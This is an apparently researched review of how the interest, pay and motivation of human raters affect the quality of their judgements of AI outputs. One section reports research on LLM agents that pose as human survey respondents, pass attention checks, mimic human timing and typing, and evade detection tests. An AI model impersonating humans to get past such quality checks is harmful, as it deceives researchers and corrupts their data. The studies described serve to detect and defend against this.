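Raters who are interested in a task can still fail an attention check. The cognitive scientist Justin Sulik points out in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* that attention can lapse briefly even when a person is trying hard. It lapses even while people watch television for pleasure. Limited English can also cause failures. The same article describes research by Leib Litman, cofounder of the survey platform CloudResearch, and colleagues on Mechanical Turk accounts with a history of poor answers. When shown pictures of things that have different names in American and Indian English, 96% of these workers gave the Indian name (for example, "brinjal" for an eggplant). Video interviews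 confirmed that such respondents were real people, some of whom spoke little English.

Asking people how motivated they are doesn't show who is engaged. In the drink-pricing study, those who failed the check rated their motivation at 5.5 out of 9, and those who passed rated theirs at 5.6. Those who failed scored lower on need for cognition, but they also contradicted themselves more on that questionnaire, so careless answering may explain part of the gap.

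### When software passes the check

Until recently, passing an attention check at least suggested that a person had read something. This began to change in 2023, when Veselovsky and colleagues reported that many crowdworkers were using language models to do a summarising task for them. By 2024, about a third of respondents in a sample from the platform Prolific said they used AI to answer open-ended questions, according to a survey cited in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025).

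Westwood, a political scientist, built an agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out a task by itself, and had it complete surveys while posing as a person of a particular age, education and income. The agent passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks. When a question told humans to type the number 17 and language models to type the first five digits of pi, it always typed 17. It also imitated human reading times, mouse movements and typing errors, so timing is a weak defence against such agents.

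The agent also filled in a need-for-cognition questionnaire with almost perfect consistency, and its score on questions about American state capitals varied with the education of the person it was imitating. It got 30% right when posing as someone who had not finished high school and 95.5% as someone with a postgraduate degree. Such an agent could presumably claim an interest in ornithology and answer an interest questionnaire and a knowledge test to match.

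Such an agent doesn't need a leading model. In *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control* (ICML 2026), Panda, Chona and colleagues ran three small open models on one computer through a mock survey, 600 times in total. The models passed the attention checks on both the text page and the image page every time. They couldn't see images, so they relied on the descriptions and file names that web designers attach to them. When the researchers replaced these with meaningless labels, success on the image check fell towards chance. But one model that could see images still did well, and blind people also rely on descriptive labels to use the web.

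In the Bayes example, suppose that 100 of the 1,000 raters are agents that always pass and the other 900 divide as before. The check then passes 648 attentive people, 54 inattentive people and all 100 agents. It reduces the share of inattentive people from 18% to 7%, but raises the share of agents from 10% to 12.5%. A stricter check of the same kind would raise the agents' share further.

### How many raters are agents?

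In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) looked for tests that people pass and AI agents fail. Ordinary attention checks were not among the five that worked best. The best test examined typing patterns. Others used instructions in transparent text, which software reads but people don't see, or a "reverse shibboleth", a question that catches agents by their superhuman abilities. Of 211 people tested in person, 2.4% failed at least one of the five tests. The failure rate varied widely across seven online platforms, from 6% on Prolific to 41% on Mechanical Turk, with the other five platforms between about 9% and 20%.

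*AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* reports far fewer agents. Andrew Gordon, a researcher at Prolific, and colleagues recruited 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. They flagged 11% to 16% of Mechanical Turk responses as automated, but no more than 1% on any other platform.

Much of the gap comes from what each study counted. Zhang and colleagues classed anyone who failed any of the five tests as potential AI. As they acknowledge, people can also fail by pasting in text or looking up an answer, which they are less likely to do with a research assistant in the room. The in-person failure rate may therefore understate how often honest online respondents fail. Gordon and colleagues relied mainly on a check for automated software and treated people using AI for help as a separate matter. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating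 online survey data?*, they also recruited people with high approval ratings, which probably removed some of the worst accounts.

The two studies' results agree more than they first appear to. Both found by far the most trouble on Mechanical Turk, which stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026. Prolific's 6% in the first study was not significantly different from the 2.4% among people tested in person. The studies disagree mainly about the platforms that fall between Mechanical Turk and Prolific.

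Prolific has a financial interest in the answer. It funded Gordon's study and created the detection tool, and Retraction Watch reports that a second author also works there and a third used to advise the company. Prolific's chief executive, Phelim Bradley, has cited the study's findings to question whether the problem is as widespread as people suggest. In a trial, the tool caught all 125 surveys completed by AI and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by people. But outside researchers cannot test the tool, and Westwood, who declined an invitation to join the study, has objected to this. Zhang and colleagues, who list only university affiliations, also ranked Prolific best, which is some reassurance about that platform.

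The responses that Gordon's team flagged also showed low comprehension and consistency, whereas real chatbots outperformed humans on nearly all of the same measures. This suggests that the tool mostly caught older scripted bots. More sophisticated agents might have escaped detection, although *Reply to Westwood* (Rothschild, Barari and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that many did. It is much easier for an agent to complete a survey that a researcher hands it than to keep up a false identity on a platform that tracks devices and behaviour over time. Gordon is also a coauthor of the reply, and Rothschild used to advise Prolific.

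One agent in Zhang and colleagues' study evaded the four tests it tried to evade, but its designer knew the tests in advance and could practise on them. The agent also cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1. Cost is less of an obstacle in rating work, because a specialist who checks medical answers may earn many times that for each task.

For most developers the bigger problem may be real raters who ask a chatbot for help. Zhang and colleagues warn that their tests may not detect this. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports a pilot study on Prolific in which 45% of participants copied or pasted on a page with an open-ended question, though not everyone who copies a question gives it to a language model.

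A rater who consults a chatbot may do very well on gold items, but only by catching the errors that the chatbot catches. If the chatbot resembles the model under review, it is likely to miss some of the same faults, and every rater who consults it is likely to share that bias. Developers could look for this bias by planting faults that attentive people notice and current chatbots miss, but they would have to find new ones as the models improve.

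## Does paying for accuracy produce better judgements?

A developer who can't tell in advance which raters will be careful can try paying all of them to be careful. Researchers can also use experiments with pay to learn about interest, because they can assign bonuses at random but can't give people a lasting interest in a subject. If interest improves judgement mainly by making people try harder, it should help on the same tasks where a bonus helps.

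### How hard is it worth trying?

Suppose that a rater chooses the amount of effort, e, that maximises

(w + v) p(e) − c(e)

The bonus for a correct verdict is w, v is what being right is worth to the rater without a bonus, p(e) is the chance of being right, and c(e) is the cost of the effort. Interest could raise v, lower c, or both. *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (Ho, Suri and colleagues, 2015) allows c to be negative for people who enjoy the work.

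The rater stops where a little more effort would cost as much as it gains:

(w + v) p′(e) = c′(e)

where p′ and c′ are the rates at which accuracy and cost rise with effort. Differentiating this condition gives the effect of a slightly larger bonus on accuracy:

dp/dw = p′(e)² / [c″(e) − (w + v) p″(e)]

The numerator is squared because the bonus must first raise effort, and the extra effort must then raise accuracy. If extra effort doesn't improve accuracy, p′ is zero and the bonus has no effect.

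Suppose a rater is choosing between two answers, so guessing is right half the time. Suppose also that the rater minds each minute of checking as much as losing 10 cents, and that accuracy after e minutes is 1 − ½ exp(−e). If w + v is at least 20 cents, the best amount of checking gives an accuracy of 1 − 10/(w + v), with w and v in cents. Below 20 cents, checking isn't worth the effort and the rater guesses.

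| Value of being right (v) | No bonus | 10-cent bonus | 25-cent bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cents | 50% | 50% | 67% |
| 25 cents | 60% | 71% | 80% |
| 100 cents | 90% | 91% | 92% |

The 10-cent bonus is too small to get the first rater to check anything. The third rater would spend over a minute and a half on each item without a bonus, so money adds very little. A bonus should therefore have the most effect on people who care somewhat, or on people who don't care but are offered a lot.

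Real schemes often pay a bonus only to raters who reach a set mark, such as 80% correct. The bonus then matters only if extra effort noticeably changes a rater's chance of reaching that mark, so it won't affect raters who are sure to pass or sure to fail.

### What happened when researchers paid for quality

Raters earn a flat fee per item even when their verdict is wrong, so raising the fee does not reward accuracy. In 2009 Mason and Watts ran two experiments on Mechanical Turk in which workers earned a fixed amount per task and could do as many tasks as they liked. According to Yin, Chen and Sun (2013), in *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets*, higher pay led people to do more tasks but not to do them better. Better-paid workers also named a higher sum as fair pay, and at every pay level that sum was more than they had received.

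Shaw, Horton and Chen compared fourteen financial and social incentive schemes in 2011 and found that quality varied little between them. Four of the schemes paid for performance, but Ho and colleagues point out that the bonus was only 3 cents on top of a 30-cent payment. Only one of the four differed significantly from the control group, and it cut workers' pay when they disagreed with other workers. Such a scheme is attractive for preference ratings because it needs no known answers. But it pays raters to predict what others will say, so it could strengthen a shared bias and hide disagreements that developers sometimes want to learn about.

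Ho and colleagues provide the best evidence that bonuses can work. They asked 1,000 Mechanical Turk workers to proofread an article containing 20 planted spelling mistakes, for a base payment of 50 cents. Some could earn another dollar by finding 75% of the mistakes that other workers found. These workers caught 1.3 more mistakes on average than workers with no bonus. However, workers who got the extra dollar unconditionally also caught 1.3 more. Making the bonus conditional only reduced the total cost per worker, from $1.50 to 97 cents.

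The success of the unconditional dollar is surprising, given what Mason and Watts found. Ho and colleagues suggest that no payment on Mechanical Turk is really unconditional, because an employer can reject bad work, and the worker then loses the fee and some of their reputation. The more a task pays, the more a worker has to lose. The researchers found support for this when they guaranteed the base payment to anyone who found a single mistake, and workers with no bonus caught 1.5 fewer mistakes. Fear of rejection may therefore make raters careful even without a bonus.

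Further proofreading experiments varied the size of the bonus and how hard it was to earn. Five cents had little or no effect, and returns diminished as the amount grew towards a dollar. When workers had to find every mistake that others had found to earn the bonus, they did not do significantly better than workers with no bonus, perhaps because some gave up. These results match two of the model's predictions: a bonus fails if it is too small, and it fails if it is too hard to earn.

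The proofreading results count only mistakes caught, so some of the gain could have come from workers being more willing to object. A second task, in which workers judged whether 20 pairs of pictures were identical, is less open to this problem. Half the pairs were identical, so a worker who objected to all of them would have scored no better than chance. Workers offered a dollar for getting 80% right gave more correct answers than workers under any other scheme, including those paid the same dollar unconditionally.

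On two transcription tasks, the same bonus made no significant difference. Workers transcribing handwriting got 95.2% of words right without a bonus, which left little room to improve. Workers transcribing heavily accented speech got only 75.4% right, but bonuses with three different pass marks did not help them either. Listening harder probably would not have helped them make out more words.

Ho and colleagues call tasks like proofreading, where more effort improves the work, "effort-responsive". To identify such tasks, they propose paying a few workers a fixed amount and checking whether those who take longer do better. Each extra minute of proofreading was associated with 0.42 more mistakes found, whereas time and quality were unrelated in the two transcription tasks. The test isn't conclusive, since people who take longer may also be more skilled or more conscientious. But the conclusion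 agrees with Camerer and Hogarth's review of 74 papers, which found that performance pay improved average results in laboratory tasks where effort helps.

Raters can catch some errors in a model's output by trying harder, but other errors require knowledge they may not have. A bonus should therefore help more with spotting a wrong sum than with spotting an invented drug interaction, unless the rater can look the interaction up.

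Raising an existing bonus may improve work less than introducing one. Yin and colleagues gave workers two tasks in a row, either clicking buttons quickly or finding five differences between two pictures. Each task paid 1 cent plus a bonus of 4, 8, 16 or 32 cents. When both tasks carried the same bonus, its size didn't affect the quality of the work, or how long people spent on the picture task. The study had no group without a bonus, and even the smallest bonus was four times the base pay, so these results don't show that bonuses have no effect.

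Changing the bonus between tasks did affect scores. Workers whose bonus rose from 4 to 32 cents improved by 0.3 picture differences more than workers who stayed at 4 cents. For workers whose bonus fell from 32 to 4 cents, the change in score was 0.62 differences worse than for those who stayed at 4 cents, although both groups had the same bonus for the second task. The true effects may be smaller, because the researchers excluded anyone who could not say correctly whether the bonus had changed. Still, a developer who offers a generous bonus and then cuts it could end up with worse work than if they had never offered it.

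Changes in pay affected button clicking more consistently than the picture task. Yin and colleagues suggest that the pictures were more interesting, so workers already had a reason to try. This explanation would fit the model, but nobody measured interest. Scores on the picture task could also only range from 0 to 5, which makes small changes harder to detect.

### Can a bonus drive out interest?

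The model treats v as fixed, but a bonus could reduce it, an effect economists call crowding out. People who used to check answers out of curiosity may start to see checking as something they do for money.

To test whether rewards undermine interest, psychologists usually reward some people for doing an interesting puzzle, then stop the rewards and leave everyone alone with the puzzle. If the rewarded people now spend less time on it than the others, the reward has undermined their interest. Cameron and Pierce reviewed this research in 1994 and concluded that rewards do not generally reduce intrinsic motivation. The main exception was a tangible reward that people expected simply for doing the task. Deci, Koestner and Ryan disagreed in a 1999 meta-analysis. They found that expected tangible rewards reduced later voluntary activity, even when people earned them by doing well, whereas praise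 tended to increase it. They also objected that the earlier review had included dull tasks, in which people had little interest to lose.

Deci and colleagues mainly measured what people do after the rewards stop. If they are right, a rater whose bonus continues has a lower v but also a positive w, and accuracy depends on the sum. Suppose that any bonus, whatever its size, takes 5 cents off v for the rater in the example who values being right at 25 cents. A 1-cent bonus would then lower accuracy from 60% to 52%, while a 25-cent bonus would raise it to 78%.

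In a 2000 study, Gneezy and Rustichini gave students fifty questions from IQ tests. As Ho and colleagues describe, a large enough bonus for correct answers improved the students' performance, but a very small bonus made them do worse than no bonus. Crowding out of the students' own motivation would explain this, though the tiny payment may also have offended them.

Interested raters have more to lose from crowding out. If a 25-cent bonus halved the value that each rater puts on being right, the rater who started at 100 cents would fall from 90% accuracy to 87%, while the rater who started at 5 cents would still improve, from 50% to 64%. A bonus could therefore make bored raters more accurate and enthusiasts less so. The pay experiments above can't test this, because none measured interest before and after. *When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of crowdsourcing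 contests by Liang and colleagues that comes closer. It found that the effect of financial rewards on effort depended on how interested people were in the task, but more effort does not always mean better judgement.

### Bonuses for people who check AI answers

An AI assistant gives raters a cheap alternative to thinking, which is to accept its answer. Holstein and colleagues show that a rater who simply maximises their own payoff will do this whenever

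P(AI is right) ≥ P(rater is right) − λ / (γ + β)

where λ is the cost of working out the answer, γ is the reward for a correct one and β is the penalty for a wrong one. Suppose that the effort costs 1 cent, a correct answer pays 6 cents and there is no penalty. A rater who would be right 80% of the time will then accept the suggestions of an AI that is right only 64% of the time. If a correct answer pays 60 cents, the AI has to be right about 78% of the time. Overreliance can therefore be a sensible response to low pay, and higher pay for accuracy should reduce it.

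Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) reported that larger rewards reduced overreliance when people solved mazes with an AI's help. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested a bonus on a more realistic oversight task and did not find this effect. Their raters, recruited through Prolific, checked the accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini chatbot, some alone and others with help from an AI fact-checker. Raters in the bonus groups could earn an extra hour's pay if they rated at least six sentences and got 80% of them right.

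The main results cover the 280 sentences about which the AI fact-checker was least certain. Unassisted raters were 67.3% accurate when they could not earn a bonus and 68.9% accurate when they could. Raters who saw the AI's selected evidence and search results were 73.3% accurate without a bonus and 72.4% accurate with one. Neither difference was statistically significant. Another version of the assistant also showed its reasoning and verdicts, and the bonus did not improve accuracy with that version either. When those verdicts were wrong, raters who saw them did significantly worse than unassisted raters, whether or not they could earn a bonus.

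The bonus seemed to help only unassisted raters on the sentences that the AI had judged wrongly, where they improved from 61.4% to 67.1%. These sentences were harder for people too, so extra effort may have made more difference. But the p-value was 0.049, and this was one of several comparisons, so the improvement could easily be due to chance.

Any of the model's three explanations could account for the lack of an overall effect. Raters offered a bonus took longer, so they may have tried harder without becoming more accurate. A patient person should eventually find the right path through a maze, but may never settle a doubtful claim by searching the web. Raters may also have already cared a lot about being right, because the tutorial tried to increase everyone's intrinsic motivation by explaining why fact-checking matters.

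The bonus may also have been too hard to win. A rater with a true accuracy of 70% would have a 42% chance of reaching the 80% mark after six sentences, but about an 11% chance after 36, roughly the average number of ratings in the main experiments. Careful raters who kept going could therefore have been less likely to win it than those who stopped early.

Practice may have helped more than money did. In a later round, unassisted raters from the same pool got 74.1% of the 280 sentences right, nearly seven percentage points more than before. But they were not exactly the same people, so some of the improvement may be due to who took part.

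Holstein and colleagues tried rewarding independent work instead. Their 180 participants had five minutes to identify up to 30 distorted images. Each image came with an AI's guess and its confidence, and participants could accept the guess or choose a category themselves. A third earned 6 pence for any correct answer. Another third earned 3 pence for a correct answer, plus 3 pence if they had chosen it themselves. For the rest, the extra payment was 6 pence, but only when the AI was unsure.

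| | No bonus | Bonus on every image | Bonus only when the AI is unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI guesses accepted | 51% | 13% | 20% |
| Correct overall | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Correct where people usually beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |

People were much less likely to accept the AI's guess if they could earn a bonus, but some only appeared to judge independently. With a bonus on every image, participants often chose to answer for themselves and then gave the AI's answer anyway. In some cases they honestly agreed with the AI, but several participants said they had done it for the money.

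The improvements in accuracy are less certain than reported. Holstein and colleagues describe the one-point overall gain from the targeted bonus as highly significant, with a t-value of 5.04. But the gain was only 0.09 standard deviations, and a t-value that high would normally require about 6,000 independent observations per group. The 60 people in the targeted group classified about 1,400 images between them. The fall in acceptance is large enough to be convincing, but the overall gain in accuracy could be noise.

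A targeted bonus also depends on the AI tending to be less confident when it is wrong. It would not encourage raters to question confident mistakes, which may be the ones that most need human oversight.

### Paying preference raters by gold items

Accuracy bonuses require questions with correct answers, and many preference comparisons have none. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) propose mixing in some comparisons that have a clear answer and paying a bonus to raters who do well on them. They treat this as a principal-agent problem, in which one party (the principal) pays another (the agent) to do work but can't observe how much effort the agent puts in.

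In one version of the model, a rater judges each item properly with probability θ and otherwise tosses a coin. If judging properly always gives the right answer on the gold items, a rater with θ = 0.6 will get 80% of them right. The company first announces the base pay, the bonus and the pass mark. The rater then chooses θ, weighing the effort against the chance of a bonus. Finally, the company estimates θ from the gold items and pays the bonus if the estimate meets the pass mark.

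Adding gold items makes the estimate more precise, but it also lets raters put in less effort. If a rater's effort stayed fixed above the pass mark, the risk of failing by bad luck would shrink exponentially with the number of gold items, n. But a rater who realises that passing has become safer can reduce their effort until they are only just above the mark. Liu and colleagues prove that the company's loss, compared with the ideal case where it could dictate effort, may then shrink only in proportion to 1/√(n log n). At that rate, going from 100 gold items to 400 would reduce the loss by a factor of about 2.3. Paying a little for each correct gold answer makes the loss shrink faster, in proportion to 1/n, but gives the company less control over how much effort the rater chooses.

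The theory implies that gold items should have definite answers and look like the rest of the work. If raters could recognise the gold items, they could save their effort for those. Liu and colleagues suggest using a reward model to find the comparisons where its predictions are most certain, then having human experts choose the gold items from among them.

In an experiment on Prolific, 90 raters each judged which of two replies was safer in nine comparisons. Two of the nine were gold items, and raters who got both right received 50 pence on top of a £1 base payment. For half of the raters, the gold items looked like all the others, while for the other half, the same two items included a sentence telling them which reply to choose. The table shows the raters' accuracy on the remaining seven comparisons.

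| | Passed both gold items | Failed at least one | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-looking gold items | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Items with an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Ordinary-looking gold items separated good raters from bad ones somewhat better, which helps in deciding whom to keep. But the difference between the two gaps is equivalent to less than a third of one comparison per rater, and Liu and colleagues report no significance test for it. The experiment also can't show whether the bonus improved anyone's work, because both groups could earn it.

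Gold items chosen because their answers are certain are usually easy, so a rater can pass them with less effort than it takes to find a subtle error. Only raters who care about being right for its own sake then have a reason to read more carefully than the bonus requires. Items selected using a reward model are probably also ones that a chatbot would get right, and the bonus gives raters another reason to ask one. If the reward model gives higher scores to long or flattering answers, the bonus could even teach raters to favour them too, unless the experts notice. Planted faults of varying difficulty would be a better basis for pay, but they take more work to prepare.

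## Do raters who work from interest or purpose do better than those who work for pay?

A developer could also look for raters who would be careful without a bonus, either because the subject interests them or because they think the work is worth doing. Researchers have studied these motives by changing what paid workers believe a task is for, and by comparing paid workers with volunteers. The first kind of study is easier to interpret because researchers can assign the stated purpose at random. Volunteers are closer to what most people mean by interested raters, but they differ from paid workers in many other ways.

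### Giving the work a purpose

In *An Assessment of Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation on Task Performance*, Rogstadius, Kostakos and colleagues (2011) had 158 crowdworkers count malaria parasites in images. Some workers believed they were helping a charity and others a drug company. Each worker earned nothing, 3 cents or 10 cents per task. The table shows their accuracy.

| Pay per task | Charity | Drug company |
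|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| 3 cents | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| 10 cents | 0.73 | 0.75 |

Averaged over the three pay levels, people working for the charity were about nine points more accurate. This is weaker evidence for purpose than it seems, because the significance test treated every task as an independent observation, and nine people did half of the work. A careful person tends to be careful on every image, so we learn much less about the charity's effect from a hundred counts by one worker than from one count by each of a hundred workers.

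Even if those nine workers did equal amounts of work, and the other 149 did equal amounts among themselves, the sample would be only as informative about differences between workers as 34 equally active people, or about six in each of the six groups. If workers' accuracy had a standard deviation of 15 points, the nine-point gap would have a standard error of about five points. The charity's advantage may be real, but one or two careless workers could explain why it disappeared at 10 cents.

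In *Breaking Monotony with Meaning*, Chandler and Kapelner (2012) ran a much larger experiment with 2,471 Mechanical Turk workers in the United States and India, who did not know they were in a study. Everyone's job was to click on the centre of each of the 90 cells in a medical image. The researchers thanked one group and told them they were marking tumour cells to help cancer researchers. They told a second group only to mark "objects of interest". A third group received the same bare instructions and a warning that the researchers would not keep their work. Workers earned 10 cents for the first image, 9 cents for the next, and so on down to 2 cents.

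| | Tumour cells | "Objects of interest" | Work discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled at least one image | 80.6% | 76.2% | 72.3% |
| Labelled five or more images | 45.6% | 37.1% | 34.3% |
| Cells marked within two pixels of the centre | 67.6% | 65.1% | 61.4% |

The tumour story persuaded more people to start and kept them working longer, but it barely improved the quality of their work. In an analysis of individual images, it raised the share of cells found by only 0.7 percentage points, well within the range of chance. The gap in the table is larger, probably because the table counts each worker equally, and people who labelled more than ten images were much less accurate on the later ones. Among Americans, the story seemed to raise accuracy by 3.9 points, but this was significant only after adjustment for factors such as age and which image was labelled. In India, accuracy was 3.1 points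 lower with the story, a difference that could easily be chance.

Workers who expected the researchers to discard their labels found 7.2 percentage points fewer of the cells than workers who got no explanation. But those who finished rated the task almost as meaningful, at 3.44 out of 5 against 3.54. Chandler and Kapelner suggest that the workers whose labels would be discarded may have clicked less carefully because they knew nobody would check the result. This fits Ho and colleagues' finding that fear of having their work rejected keeps workers careful.

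These figures cover only people who labelled at least one image. Those the warning drove away would probably have done poor work, so the true drop in quality may be larger. The tumour story may also have kept some half-hearted workers who would otherwise have left, which could hide an improvement among the rest. The quality measure also left out clicks where there was no cell, so workers could have scored higher just by clicking more readily.

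### Purpose is not interest

Giving workers a purpose can make a dull task more meaningful to them without making it much more interesting. In Chandler and Kapelner's study, Americans who heard the tumour story rated the task 1.3 points more meaningful on a five-point scale than those who did not, but only 0.3 points more enjoyable.

In the previous section's model of effort, a good cause raises the value of being right, but it doesn't necessarily make the effort less unpleasant, as interest can. Reading one sentence about cancer research also can't teach anyone to recognise a tumour. A good cause may even favour quantity over quality, because someone who wants to help as many patients as possible could reasonably label more images instead of labelling each one more carefully.

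Curiosity is closer to interest, at least to situational interest. In *Curiosity Killed the Cat, but Makes Crowdwork Better*, Law, Yin and colleagues (2016) cut a recording of an article into 30 clips, put them out of order, and had Mechanical Turk workers transcribe them. Workers had to transcribe three clips for 45 cents, and could then stop or continue for one cent per clip, which was too little for money to explain much of their persistence.

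The researchers based the design on a theory that people become curious when they notice a small gap in what they know. Some workers saw a question about the article and could guess the answer. For some of them, each finished clip also uncovered part of the text or two more squares of a hidden photograph. These methods led workers to transcribe more clips without reducing their accuracy. The effect was larger for duller articles. To identify those, the researchers had asked 98 other workers which articles they most wanted to read. An essay about the tennis player Roger Federer did far worse in that poll than articles about salt or imposter syndrome.

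Curiosity may still improve accuracy. Transcription was also the task on which Ho and colleagues' bonuses made no significant difference, and the hidden photograph rewarded workers for finishing a clip rather than for transcribing it well. A rating screen that revealed the right answer after each verdict would tie curiosity more closely to accuracy, but only for items whose answers were already known.

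### Volunteers who look for planets

People who volunteer for a task are more likely to have a lasting interest in it. In the citizen science project Planet Hunters, volunteers examine graphs of a star's brightness over about 35 days. If a planet passes in front of the star, the brightness dips by a fraction equal to

(radius of the planet)² / (radius of the star)²

Seen from far away, Jupiter passing in front of the Sun would dim it by about 1%, while Earth would dim it by only 0.01%. Stars also flicker and telescope measurements contain errors, so it is easy to miss a small dip or see one that isn't there.

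The project's scientists had added simulated planets to some of the real graphs, creating gold items. *Volunteering vs. Work for Pay* (Mao, Kamar and colleagues, 2013) compared the volunteers with 356 Mechanical Turk workers on 250 of these graphs and 750 without planets. The researchers randomly assigned the paid workers to earn a fixed amount per mark, per graph or per minute, regardless of accuracy. In the table, precision is the share of marks that fell on a real dip, and recall is the share of dips that people marked.

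| | Volunteers | Paid per mark | Paid per graph | Paid per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.656 | 0.635 | 0.660 | 0.713 |
| Recall | 0.518 | 0.485 | 0.454 | 0.497 |
| Marks per graph | 1.25 | 1.90 | 1.38 | 1.35 |
| Seconds per graph | 50 | 28 | 21 | 35 |

Volunteers found slightly more of the planets than workers paid by the minute, but a larger share of the volunteers' marks were wrong. The harmonic mean of the share of planets found and the share of marks that were correct, a standard combined score, was 0.58 for volunteers and 0.59 for the paid workers. Decent hourly pay and a short tutorial therefore produced work about as good as the volunteers'.

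The way people were paid mattered as much as whether they were paid. Workers paid for each mark made about 40% more marks than those paid by the minute, but they found no more planets. In a pilot, different workers earned more than twice as much per mark but made only slightly more marks. Mao and colleagues suggest that workers paid per mark may "see" more dips without being dishonest. A developer who pays raters for each error they report could likewise get more false alarms and no fewer misses.

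The volunteers' main advantage was on difficult graphs. On the easiest graphs, their precision was significantly lower than that of workers paid by the graph or by the minute. But their precision fell more slowly as the planets became harder to see, and on the hardest graphs it was significantly higher than that of workers paid by the graph or by the mark. The volunteers' recall on the hardest graphs was also among the best.

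The comparison does not isolate the effect of interest. Some volunteers were amateur astronomers keen enough to write their own software to analyse the data, but they had also had much more practice than the paid workers and probably knew more astronomy. The volunteers also used a different interface and tutorial. Some of them had extra questions to answer, so their 50 seconds per graph does not prove that they looked harder.

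Volunteers also differ widely in how much work they do. Sauermann and Franzoni, in *Crowd science user contribution patterns and their implications*, studied seven projects that began in 2010, including Planet Hunters. On average, 73% of the people who tried a project never came back, and they did 15% of the work. The most active tenth did 79%. A result for "volunteers" may therefore mostly describe a small group of regulars who stayed interested after the others got bored and left.

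In six of the seven projects, these regulars, the most active tenth, worked faster than everyone else, by 14% on average across all seven. But they typically had no such lead on their first day, and gained it over later visits. If interest improved performance directly, the keenest people should have stood out from the start. The result fits better with the idea that interested people return more often and become skilled through practice, although Sauermann and Franzoni measured speed here, not accuracy.

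### Correcting a public database

Wallace, Massachi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fair and Equitable Incentives to Motivate Paid and Unpaid Crowd Contributions*, compared paid and unpaid contributors on the same website at the same time. Their site, Drafty, is a public spreadsheet of computer science professors that anyone can edit. In March and April 2023, 2,723 ordinary visitors used the site, and the researchers hired 115 workers on Prolific to add missing professors. The researchers then checked 341 unpaid edits and 340 paid ones by hand.

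| Information | Unpaid visitors correct | Paid workers correct |
|---|---|---|
| Name | 98% | 94% |
| University | 98% | 98% |
| PhD institution | 98% | 79% |
| Bachelor's institution | 87% | 78% |
| Research field | 96% | 63% |
| Year of joining the university | 94% | 50% |

The visitors were 1.9 times as accurate as paid workers on the year a professor had joined, which is often hard to find, and 1.5 times as accurate on research field, which requires some knowledge of computer science. Paid workers got the joining year wrong half the time, about eight times as often as visitors did.

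Both effort and knowledge seem to have contributed. Paid workers often left the bachelor's degree blank, which suggests that they gave up looking. They also confused artificial intelligence with machine learning, which more diligence might not have prevented. Some mistakes could have either cause. Workers sometimes entered another year from the professor's webpage as the joining year, perhaps because they were in a hurry or had never read an academic CV.

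In a survey of 121 unpaid visitors and paid workers, the visitors rated their interest in computer science at 4.3 out of 5 and their knowledge of it at 3.8. Paid workers' average interest was between 2.8 and 3.0, depending on how much they earned, and their knowledge between 2.4 and 2.9. Since the visitors scored higher on both, the comparison can't show whether interest or knowledge made them accurate. Many visitors may also have needed the facts to be right. For example, students use the site to look for supervisors, and a wrong research field could waste their time.

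Visitors also had an easier job in one respect, because they could edit whatever they liked. The researchers told each paid worker which university to cover and asked for six pieces of information about a new professor, whereas a visitor might have added their own supervisor from memory. Raters who choose their own items will tend to choose ones they already understand, so their accuracy will overstate how well they would do on a random batch of a model's outputs.

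Higher pay did not close the gap. Paid workers were 79% accurate at $8 an hour, 76% at $12 and 73% at $16, and these differences were not significant. Wallace and colleagues also asked people to choose between hypothetical tasks that differed in pay, length, difficulty and other features. Among both paid and unpaid people, those whose edits were all correct gave less weight to pay and more to how they perceived the task. Perception included whether a task looked ethical, helpful to others or interesting, so the result is better evidence about intrinsic motivation and purpose together than about interest in the subject.

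### Who stays when a task is clearer

Lyons and Zhang (2019), in *Trade-offs in motivating volunteer effort*, show how much a slightly different invitation can change volunteers' work. They invited 3,300 volunteers on the citizen science platform Zooniverse to classify photographs of East African rangeland by features such as grass, trees and animals. A random third saw extra sentences about what the project would achieve, such as advancing machine learning. Another third saw sentences about the work itself and how it would save the researchers from hiring student assistants. The rest saw neither. In total, 197 people took part.

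Volunteers who read about the project's outcome got every question about a photograph right 49% of the time, compared with 35% for those who got no extra information. Those who read about the work itself did so 45% of the time, which was not a significant improvement. Volunteers who got no extra information classified more photographs, more than twice as many as those who read about the work. The number of fully correct classifications and the total time spent did not differ significantly between the groups.

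The extra sentences may have made the same kind of people work more carefully, or they may have changed who took part. Lyons and Zhang can't tell which, because they couldn't observe the characteristics of people who opened the invitation and decided against it. About the same number of people took part in each group, but the groups could still have attracted different kinds of people. The group with no extra information was the least accurate, even though its members reported spending the most time on Zooniverse projects, 7 to 10 hours a month. This is only a hint that people who give a lot of time to a hobby don't always take much care with each item, because fewer than half of the participants answered the survey about time spent.

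A developer may not care why a clearer description helps. If some volunteers leave once they understand the work and those who stay are more accurate, the ratings still improve. But this selection makes volunteers' results a poor guide to how a fixed group of employees would respond to the same description, because employees can't decline a batch of outputs as easily as a volunteer can close a webpage.

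### How strongly does intrinsic motivation predict performance?

The comparisons so far involve a handful of tasks. *Intrinsic Motivation and Extrinsic Incentives Jointly Predict Performance* (Cerasoli, Nicklin and Ford, 2014) pooled 183 sets of results from 212,468 people in schools, workplaces and physical activities. Correlations between intrinsic motivation and performance ranged from 0.21 to 0.45. If both follow a bell curve, the more intrinsically motivated of two randomly chosen people will perform better between 57% and 65% of the time. Intrinsic motivation is therefore useful for predicting the average performance of a large group, but using it to hire individuals would lead to many mistakes.

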